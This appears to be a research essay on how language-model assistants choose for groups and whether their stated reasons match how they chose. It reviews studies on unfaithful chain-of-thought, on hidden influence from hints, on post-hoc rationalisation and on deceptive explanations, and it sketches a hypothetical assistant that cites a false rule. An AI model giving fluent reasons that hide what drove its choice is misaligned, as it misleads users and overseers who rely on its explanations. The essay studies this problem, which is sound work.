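The defence also depends on what happens to the extra welfare. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (2019) argues that the case for maximising welfare rests on a belief that the gain will eventually reach everyone who contributed to it. In the four-good problem, moving from 47, 45, 52 to 47, 93, 20 raises the total by 16, with Person 2 gaining 48 and Person 3 losing 32. If Person 2 paid Person 3 an amount worth 40 to each of them, both would end up 8 better off, and the move would be hard to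 call unfair. Without a payment or a later turn to benefit, Person 3 stays 32 worse off while Person 2 keeps the full gain of 48.

The older models rarely arranged such compensation when they could. One of Hosseini and Khanna's problems included 5 units of money, enough to bring all three people to exactly 45 without wasting anything. Human participants found that solution 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%. The other two models never found it.

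Adding up values makes sense only if the numbers mean the same thing for everyone. They might if they measure how much each company team would produce with a machine, but probably don't if people make up their own ratings. If Person 3 doubled every number, to 46, 50, 64 and 40, while wanting the goods no more than before, Person 3's values would be the highest for all four goods, and the allocation with the highest total would give Person 3 everything. The doubling wouldn't change which allocations are envy-free, EF1 or proportional, because these criteria only compare a person's values with that same person's other values.

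## Whether the reasons come before or after the choice

A language model can write its reasons before or after its choice. In the group recommendation experiment by Waterschoot and colleagues, the reply had a field for the recommended items, followed by one for the explanation. In the poker experiment, the models wrote their estimates and their rule before each decision. The order affects how much a reader can learn from the reasons, because of the way these models produce text.

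### One token at a time

A language model predicts its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token it picks becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. If the four friends' assistant names a restaurant and then gives a reason, the probability of its reply is

P(choice | ratings) × P(reason | ratings, choice)

The reason doesn't appear in the first factor. When the assistant starts on the reason, "Restaurant B" is already part of the text it is continuing, so the likeliest continuation is an argument for B. Had it happened to write "Restaurant A", it would probably have gone on to argue for A. If the reason comes first, the probability is

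P(reason | ratings) × P(choice | ratings, reason)

and the choice can depend on what the assistant has written. Once it has written out the totals 12, 13 and 8, for instance, it only has to find the largest.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes such written steps as external memory. A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of a calculation it can complete before it writes the next token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit because the model can look the result up later.

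A stated reason can be true or false whether it comes before or after the choice. An assistant may work out all three totals internally, write "Restaurant B" and then correctly report that B had the highest total. Or it may lean towards B from the start and write reasoning that leads to B before naming it as the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and picked an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce that answer. Similarly, if a user asks for a restaurant and adds "I think B suits everyone", the assistant could work backwards from B to fill in a scoring table.

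Even when a model gives its reasons after its choice, the request for them is already in the prompt and can itself change the choice. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation requires making the decision and writing the explanation in separate steps, which a single prompt for both doesn't do. Among the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested on gambles, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller ones made much the same choices whether they were prompted for no explanation, one sentence or full mathematical reasoning. Two others changed their choices when prompted for the mathematics.

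### The same dilemmas in both orders

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave dozens of models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and one of two groups will die. The groups had one to five members, who differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. In one condition the models reasoned step by step before deciding, and in the other they decided first and then gave their reasoning.

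A judge model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, meaning that they appealed to results such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution. The other eight were deontological, appealing to duties or rules such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers scored the balance roughly as

(C − D) / (C + D + O)

where C, D and O are the counts of consequentialist, deontological and other reasons, with more weight on those the judge listed first. The score runs from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist).

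| | Decision first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Score for reasons, all dilemmas | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| Dilemmas about age | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| Dilemmas about gender | −0.003 | −0.143 |
| Dilemmas about social status | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| Dilemmas about fitness | 0.243 | 0.028 |
| Share of choices that saved the larger group | 0.641 | 0.792 |

The last row covers only the 320 dilemmas with groups of unequal size. When the decision came first, the models gave more reasons about results but saved the larger group less often. These findings are compatible because a model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can cite the doctor's future patients, which counts as a consequentialist reason. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides at once relies more on associations with kinds of people, then cites benefits to justify its choice.

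The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. The models made different choices in the two orders, so their reasons may differ partly because they were accurately explaining different choices. Comparing only the dilemmas in which a model chose the same group both times would remove this problem. The accuracy of the judge's labels for reasons given after the choice is also unknown, because the researchers checked the judge against human labels only on responses where the reasons came first.

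Reasons written before the decision also predicted decisions better than reasons written after it. For example, models that cited the number of lives more often tended to save the larger group more often, and such correlations were generally much stronger when the reasons came first. But these correlations are across whole models, so they don't show that a given reason led to a given decision. Samway and colleagues say they cannot establish causality.

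They also paired six reasoning models, trained to deliberate at length, with similar ordinary models that gave their reasons first. The reasoning models saved the larger group more often in all six pairs, and their reasons were more consequentialist in five. Asking ordinary models to reason first made their reasons less consequentialist, while extra training in reasoning made them more so. Both changes came with more choices that saved the larger group, so the type of reason is evidently a poor guide to the choice.

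If group recommendations behave like these dilemmas, putting the explanation field before the recommendation field would change some recommendations as well as the explanations.

### Arguments for either answer

Reasoning written before an answer can still leave out what produced that answer. The best-known early evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues summarise. The prompt contained worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) never mentioned the pattern and gave other grounds for the wrong answers.

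Such planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same behaviour without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and had 15 leading models reason before answering yes or no. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of these runs it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres the two places are in. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. Its reasoning included the argument that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

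The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and its errors went in the same direction. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). These figures are shares of question pairs, not of false explanations. The strict standard probably misses milder cases.

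Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible cause. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, so its reasoning could be a true account of different facts. They doubt that this explains everything, because the biases were systematic, with models sometimes keeping their facts for one version of a question and altering them for the other. The lean towards yes or no was also partly detectable inside the model before it began to reason.

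The test would be easy to adapt to groups, with less of this uncertainty, because the ratings are in the prompt and the model has few facts to recall. The friends could ask whether Restaurant A is fairer to them than B, and then, in a new conversation, whether B is fairer than A. A model that tends to answer yes could justify both answers without an arithmetical error, by citing A's higher minimum rating (2 against 1) in the first and B's higher total (13 against 12) in the second. Only someone who saw both explanations would notice that the model had changed its standard of fairness.

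### Influences that go unmentioned

Later experiments with planted hints have covered many more models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a user's suggested answer. In the 10,276 cases where the hint influenced the answer, the share in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier test by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

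Users may see even fewer acknowledgements than these figures suggest. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, though final answers are also much shorter and leave out a lot. Overall rates also differed by up to 12.9 percentage points across three ways of classifying the same cases.

In a group, the most common hint probably comes from the person who types the request. Suppose Anna writes the prompt and mentions that she loves Restaurant B. If the assistant would otherwise have picked A, her remark changed the choice, but the assistant can still justify it with B's total of 13, which is accurate. In Young's experiment, the models acknowledged hints that appealed to a user's opinion in 53.9% of the cases where the hint had an effect.

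Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a larger gap. Eleven models mentioned hints unprompted in 20.7% of trials, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for a Qwen model with few trials. When asked afterward whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

The 20.7% covers all trials, including those where a model ignored the hint and answered on other grounds. In those trials, an explanation that omits the hint isn't false. The 99.4% comes from a leading question. When Mehta told models at the start to look for hints and report them, they reported all of the real ones in the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. So if Anna asks, "Did my comment affect your choice?", a yes may be weak evidence that it did.

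### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the inference behind all the hint experiments. A model's computation is spread over a large network, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

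They tested this on three small models. The usual hint test classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, which shows that the reasoning had some effect on the answer. In another test, they made a model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one of the models, at least one step mattered in half or more of the cases they could test.

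Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. For a hint that quoted a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in the layout of the examples. They take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness.

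That measure is generous. If each response has a probability q of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k responses does is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.13 and k = 16, this is 0.89. A model could therefore come close to 90% while omitting the hint from about seven in eight explanations, and a group normally gets only one explanation.

Finally, they used a method that separates direct from indirect effects and found that reasoning which never mentioned the hint could still carry part of the hint's influence to the answer. In the restaurant case, Anna's remark might lead the assistant to write about how many people rated B highly, and writing that might lead it to pick B. The written reasoning would then be part of the cause of the choice, but Alex, Sam and Leo still wouldn't learn that Anna's remark had prompted it.

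In reply, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem and that an explanation need not describe every internal step. But they say it must include all the critical causes, the conclusion must depend on the steps it gives, and the reasoning should meet the usual standards of logic. Wang and colleagues removed internal features to see which ones supported an answer, and found that some causally important concepts never appeared in the written reasoning.

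Zaman and Srivastava are right that silence about an influence doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. But their objection seems weaker for group choices. The hint test they criticise counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. If the friends would have gone to a different restaurant without Anna's remark, an explanation that omits it leaves out what they would most want to know. Omitting how the assistant broke a tie between two equally good tables would matter less.

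### Choices that exist before the reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes any reasoning, it can only use the reasoning to justify that answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early decisions in reasoning models that could choose whether to call an external tool. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the decision. The probe predicted it with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written a token of reasoning. They then altered the internal activity to push the model towards the other decision. This changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning.

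However, being able to predict a decision early doesn't mean that the model has already made it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that, in calculations with carried digits, a model's own preferred answer usually became consistently correct only near the end of its reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers interrupted two small Qwen models after the first step of school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. At that point, the models could answer fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

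*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) failed to reproduce early predictability in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, a probe identified that option 79.4% of the time and the eventual answer only 30.3% of the time. In such cases the probe mostly picked up what the model was about to write. The experiment used one small model and a shorter stretch of text than earlier work, and the paper doesn't treat its result as a contradiction of that work.

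The kind of question probably explains part of the disagreement. A model can decide whether to search the web from surface features of the request, but it can't solve a long sum that way. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that a model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning mostly when it already strongly favoured one answer.

Choosing for a group can involve both kinds of question. A model could decide at the outset whether to go by the total or by the lowest rating, much as it decides to use a tool. It may have to write out the sums to find the highest total among 50 hotels. Those sums could then be how the model found the winner under ADD, yet reveal nothing about why it used ADD. This is a guess from experiments on other tasks, but it suggests that visible arithmetic is better evidence of how a model applied a rule than of why it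 chose that rule.

### General principles and particular choices

A group could ask its assistant how it generally makes such choices, instead of asking for reasons each time, and compare the answer with the choices it makes. Economists call the general answer a stated preference and the pattern in the choices a revealed preference.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios. For a principle P, they measured the difference

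D = | Pr(P | context) − Pr(P) |

where Pr(P) is how often the model endorsed the principle over ten rewordings of the general question, and Pr(P | context) is how often it followed the principle in the scenarios. If a model endorses equal shares nine times in ten but follows that principle in seven scenarios out of ten, D is 0.2. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the five questions about equality and fairness it was lower, at 0.203 and 0.248, the smallest gap of any category for both models.

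A model can state a general principle and then choose differently without being inconsistent. For example, Gu and colleagues asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one scenario for that question involved a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into two other people. Someone could accept the first and refuse the second because it sacrifices two people instead of one. An assistant could likewise endorse protecting the least satisfied member of a group, yet choose an option with a much higher total when its lowest rating is only one point lower. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model infers a guiding principle from each situation. If so, every reason it gives could be true of the choice it explains, even if its general statement was a poor predictor of that choice.

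The form of the question also strongly affects how well a model's stated preferences match its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the rank correlation between its stated and revealed orderings of the values was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because its weakest preferences dropped out. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas too reduced the correlation to about zero or below for many models, because they then made too few firm choices to rank the values reliably.

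An assistant that must say whether it goes by the total or the lowest rating may name a rule it only slightly favours, in which case the question itself creates some of the mismatch. Reminding the model of its answer does not reliably fix this. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions, its choices rarely moved closer to the ranking and often moved further away.

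### Can a model report its own weights?

A general principle leaves room for interpretation, but a numerical weight doesn't. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report such weights by first giving them weights that the researchers knew. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, for instance ceiling height or floor area, and preferred the option with the higher score:

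U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, put on a common scale. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights the models had learned from new choices the models made, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported and learned weights.

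| | No training on the choices | Trained on the choices | Also trained on accurate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, a model couldn't guess them from common sense. It was as likely to have learned to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Each report also came in a new conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its choices and work out weights to fit them. The reports therefore contained information about how the models chose, but with a correlation of 0.54, they accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the learned weights.

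The models' existing preferences are closer to ordinary use, because assistants aren't normally trained on the preferences of fictional characters. For 100 new decision-makers, the correlation between the weights the models already used and the ones they reported was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Training on accurate reports about the original characters raised it to 0.71 and 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. A model that learns to choose in a certain way may simply also learn to describe itself accurately.

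A model can also learn the choices long before it can describe them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the design with open models, whose internals they could examine. Early in training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never gave accurate reports, and for two of them the reports correlated negatively with the choices.

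Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether accurate reports came from the same source as the choices. In models with accurate reports, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 in these models and 0.08 in the others. Scores in the two groups overlapped too much to classify a single model reliably. The results also do not rule out a model whose reports come from a separate source and match its choices by coincidence.

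Without such evidence, a model's fluent account of its method may just be a textbook description. Barez and colleagues cite how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a rough estimate of the sum with other shortcuts, but when asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. "I averaged everyone's ratings" could likewise be a textbook description.

Asking a model whether a specific change would alter its choice may get a better answer than asking for its reasons. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change their behaviour, then checked the predictions by making the change. In one case, renaming a function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the number of responses in which Gemma 3 27B misstated the function's range from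 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. The training improved predictions on new kinds of prompt, but training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. The friends could ask a similar question, such as "Would you still pick B if Anna had given it a 2?", and check the answer by making the change.

### From attributes to members

The experiments on weights used attributes of products. Applying their design to the members of a group is an inference, but the mathematics is the same if each member's rating takes the place of an attribute:

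U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ r(i, x)

A researcher could invent many groups, give the members of each group hidden weights, and train a model on choices that follow those weights. The researcher would then use new choices to confirm that the model had learned the weights, and ask it to report them in a separate conversation. To test an ordinary assistant, the researcher would skip the training, estimate the weights from the assistant's choices by regression, as Freedman and Toni did for attributes, and compare the estimates with the weights the assistant reports.

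Models may report less accurately how they weigh people's preferences than how they weigh features such as floor area and light, because equal weighting is the socially expected answer only for people. A model might say "I gave everyone equal weight" about a group of friends whatever it did. Correlating the reported weights with the actual ones wouldn't reveal this, because a correlation is undefined when all the reported weights are the same.

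Correlation is also a weak measure here because adding the same amount to every weight leaves it unchanged. In the next example, the correlation between actual and reported weights is 1.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Score with actual weights | Score with reported weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weight | 20 | 10 | 0 | | |
| Reported weight | 60 | 50 | 40 | | |
| Ratings of X | 7 | 5 | 1 | 190 | 710 |
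| Ratings of Y | 5 | 6 | 9 | 160 | 960 |

The model ignores member 3 and picks X. It reports giving member 3 more than a quarter of the total weight, which would have made Y win by a wide margin. A study of groups should therefore compare each member's share of the total weight, or count how often the reported weights lead to the choice the model made.

Some rules, such as LMS, have no fixed weights. A model that followed LMS would be wrong about how it chose if it reported any weights, equal or not. The researcher would have to ask a different question, such as whose rating decided each restaurant's score.

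## How group members respond to explanations

How much a mismatched rationale can harm a group depends partly on whether anyone notices the mismatch. Researchers have mostly studied an easier case, in which ordinary code applied an aggregation rule and the explanation named that rule. They disagree about whether the explanation helped even in that case.

### Two studies of the same four friends

Tran, Atas and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Social Choice-based Explanations in Group Recommender Systems*, reported that explanations did best when they appealed to the preferences of the whole group or of the majority. *Social Choice-based Explanations* (2020) describes the study more fully. The participants were 135 staff and students at universities in Austria and Vietnam, who read about four friends choosing among three restaurants. Each participant saw six explanations, one at a time, and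 rated from 1 to 5 how much each one made the recommendation seem fair, helped the friends agree on it and made them more satisfied with it.

The researchers then ranked all the ratings from lowest to highest. The table shows the average rank for each of the five short explanations. If people had rated them alike, each average would be about 117.

| Rule in the explanation | Restaurant | Fairness | Consensus | Satisfaction |
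|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | B | 144 | 144 | 132 |
| APP | B | 136 | 126 | 131 |
| "Majority" | B | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| LMS | A | 115 | 119 | 118 |
| MPL | C | 57 | 63 | 70 |

Only the MPL explanation differed significantly from the others. But the explanations came with different restaurants, and three of the four friends had given Restaurant C the lowest possible rating. People may have disliked the restaurant, whatever they thought of the explanation. The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any of these explanations was better than none.

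Participants did rate the MPL explanation as fairer when it also mentioned that the choice supported Alex, who had done badly in earlier decisions. They had seen only one month's ratings, so they took this history on trust. A similar sentence made the ADD explanation seem worse at bringing the group to agreement. Promises to favour the losers next time made no significant difference to perceived fairness or consensus.

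Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, used the same friends and ratings but had participants rate the recommendation itself. Each of the 399 participants saw one recommendation, with no explanation, a short explanation or a detailed one. The explanations made no significant difference to perceived fairness, consensus or satisfaction (p = 0.71, 0.87 and 0.86). The aggregation rule made a large difference, and MPL scored lowest on all three measures.

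The change of question probably explains much of the disagreement. People who are asked whether an explanation makes a choice seem fair may say yes because the explanation sounds reasonable, even if they would have thought the choice just as fair without it. Seeing six explanations in a row also encourages people to compare them. The results for LMS show how much the set-up can matter. It ranked below ADD and "Majority" in the earlier study, but Barile and colleagues' participants found it significantly fairer than APP and "Majority".

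The doubtful claim that nobody had "a real problem" with Restaurant A appeared in the short LMS explanation. If this claim had annoyed people, the LMS recommendation should have scored lower with the explanation than without it. Barile and colleagues found no sign that the effect of explanations depended on the rule, but they had only about 27 people for each combination of rule and explanation, so they could easily have missed such a difference.

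### Larger groups and harder choices

People may not need help to judge a choice among three restaurants, so Barile and colleagues ran a second experiment with ten. In it, 288 people judged recommendations for groups of five friends. Each participant saw four groups: one with similar tastes, one with widely different tastes, one split into two camps, and one with a single dissenter.

Explanations again made no significant difference (p = 0.60, 1.00 and 0.64), but the make-up of the group did. Recommendations scored lower for groups with different tastes or a single dissenter, and the best rule also varied with the type of group. MPL did worst when there was a dissenter but was among the best when tastes were similar, presumably because the others in such a group are likely to enjoy a dish that one friend loves.

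There was one hint that explanations might affect perceived fairness more in some types of group than in others. The interaction between explanation and group type had a p-value of 0.005, which narrowly missed the 0.003 threshold the researchers had set because they were testing 15 hypotheses. They had also chosen their sample sizes to detect medium-sized effects, so both experiments could have missed a small benefit.

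An explanation could still help people understand a rule without making them like the result. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 271 people and three rules (ADD, LMS and APP). Every group had one dissenter. Participants first worked through six examples, guessing each recommendation and then seeing the system's choice. Some saw no explanation, some saw a sentence naming the rule, and some saw that sentence with a bar chart. All participants then answered six questions about new groups, two of each type in the table.

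| Share of correct answers | Predict the recommendation | Find a change that would alter it | Judge whether a recommendation is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Text | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Text and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

Neither overall accuracy nor people's ratings of their own understanding differed significantly between the three conditions. Text alone seemed to help people judge recommendations, by nine points, but chance is a likely explanation because people who saw the same text with a chart did hardly better than those who saw neither. Understanding depended on the rule, with higher accuracy for LMS than for APP.

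The questions in the last column look easiest partly because they had only two possible answers, while the others had at least four. On the score S used earlier, 82% with two options and 73% with four both come to 0.64. Even so, people who had never been told the rule could usually spot a recommendation that broke it. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues suggest that people paid little attention to the explanation because they felt they already had enough information from the ratings and past choices.

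This is encouraging because it means people can catch a misapplied rule. But the participants could see everyone's ratings, had practised on six examples, and were asked whether the recommendation was correct. Friends who tell an assistant in a chat that they "quite fancy Thai" have no table of ratings to check, and nobody asks them to look for a mistake.

### When the reader has lost the vote

The participants in all these studies were judging for other people and had no stake in the outcome. Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, gave participants a stake. Each of the 465 participants played one of 29 voters ranking three brands of cereal, and received a bonus that depended on which brand won. The winning brand was never the participant's first choice. Participants saw all the votes and the winner,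 but not the rule for choosing it.

The researchers picked the winners by hand, not by a rule, and for two of the vote tables they used different winners with different participants. They then produced reasons to support the winners in two ways. In the first, they took six standard criteria, such as first-place votes and head-to-head wins, kept those on which the winner came first, and presented up to three with the clearest lead. In the second, they asked online workers for reasons to support the winner and used the three that other workers found most convincing.

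Both kinds of reason made people more satisfied with the result and more willing to accept it. The improvement closed 13% to 22% of the gap between the average score without reasons and a perfect score. It was larger for people whose last choice had won. Reasons helped most when the winner did not have the most first-place votes, which is when people would most naturally ask why it won.

This result seems to conflict with Barile and colleagues' findings, but the tasks were quite different. The voters had money at stake, the vote tables were harder to take in than twelve restaurant ratings, and most of the explanations gave several reasons. These differences could plausibly explain the different results, though no study has varied them one at a time.

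This is the group study most relevant to concerns about post-hoc justification. The reasons selected by criteria were true, but they had not produced the winner. They could support either winner from the same votes, yet people who had lost money were more content after reading them. Some of the workers' reasons cited a criterion on which another brand did better. Overall, those reasons raised satisfaction about as much as the others did, but only the others significantly reduced the share of people who thought another brand should have won. However, Alape Suryanarayana and colleagues never told participants that a particular rule had decided the vote, so they did not test how people respond to a false claim about the rule.

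### Empty reasons

In the 1970s, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience, but examined it more closely when more was at stake. Researchers now call such explanations "placebic".

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations on 189 people learning when to start claiming US Social Security payments. After each practice case, participants saw the right answer with a useful explanation, an empty one or none. On a later test without help, those who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, who did no better than those given none. Yet participants found the useful and empty explanations equally satisfying.

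Shymanski and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did. Liu found that they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them.

People sometimes notice when an explanation is nonsense. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones for three classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. When the classifier was right 76% of the time, people trusted it most with faithful explanations and mistrusted it most with random ones. When it was right only 3% of the time, explanations made no difference to trust, because people could see that the classifier was useless.

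Language models seldom write random explanations, so this protection may not help much. An explanation like "Restaurant B suits the group best" is closer to a placebo, since it sounds like a reason for the recommendation but adds nothing to it.

### Fluent but false reasons

A false but plausible reason is probably harder to catch than an empty one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their facts or logic. Deliberately deceptive explanations can exploit this tendency, and *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that they can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

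Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics questions that were too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw no explanation accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who read an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer accepted 75% and 58%. With only 25 people in each condition, the rise for wrong answers could be due to chance. The abstract describes such explanations as persuasive but not informative. This is too strong, because accepted answers were most likely to be wrong when people saw no explanation. People who read arguments both for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, about 47%.

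Those explanations were about whether an answer was correct, but a group also needs to know how the model chose. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues that comes closer to this. People who saw a single response, as a group usually does, trusted it equally whether its explanation was faithful or unfaithful.

Reading the model's full reasoning may not help either. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, altered models' reasoning to find out which steps influenced later ones, then asked people to identify the influential steps. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority vote was right only 42% of the time. So a group member who reads that the assistant added up everyone's ratings can't easily tell whether that step affected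 the choice.

*How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) shows how a model can write a convincing reason for a choice made on other grounds. One recommender in the study suggested the most popular songs or films to everybody, regardless of taste. A fixed template that cited this popularity scored about 2 out of 5 for overall quality. Language models that knew the user's history wrote explanations linking the same items to that user's tastes, and these scored about 4. For songs, the template scored 1.0 for transparency and the models' explanations scored as much as 3.7, although the template gave the real basis for the choice. GPT-4.1-mini assigned the scores. It also wrote some of the explanations and may have favoured its own style, so people might react differently.

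### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment in which group members saw a rationale naming one aggregation rule for a choice made with a different rule. Existing studies suggest a fairly simple design for one. Three people rate two restaurants from 0 to 10, and each receives a bonus that depends on their own rating of the restaurant the assistant picks.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total | Lowest |
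|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant X | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| Restaurant Y | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

ADD picks restaurant X, which has the highest total, and LMS picks restaurant Y, which has the highest minimum. Half the groups would get X and the other half Y. Within each half, the assistant would cite the highest total to some groups and the highest minimum to the rest, so half the rationales would be false. Each restaurant would appear with both rationales, so the researcher could separate reactions to the rationale from reactions to the restaurant, which Tran and colleagues could not do. Additional groups would get no rationale, or a vague one such as "this suits everyone best".

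One of the two false rationales may be easier to catch than the other. If the assistant picks X and claims to have protected the least satisfied member, Member 1 has reason to be suspicious because they rated X a 2. If it picks Y and claims that Y has the highest total, Members 2 and 3 have a motive to object, but they have to add up everyone's ratings to find the error. Hiding the other members' ratings from some participants would show how much detection depends on seeing those ratings.

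Satisfaction and perceived fairness would be worth measuring for comparison with earlier work, but they can't show whether anyone noticed the mismatch. A better measure is whether participants will give up a little of their bonus to have the choice checked against the stated rule. The researcher should ask directly about a mismatch only at the end, because the question would prompt people to look for one. The experiment would need about 160 people in each condition to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of participants who request a check.

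An assistant might always choose Member 2's favourite restaurant but cite the total whenever that restaurant also has the highest total. The group couldn't detect this from a single dinner. They would need to see perhaps ten choices, including several where Member 2's favourite doesn't have the highest total, and then predict the next one. If people who had read the false rationale kept predicting the restaurant with the highest total, they would have believed the explanation over the choices they had seen.

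## Why a false rationale makes a decision harder to contest

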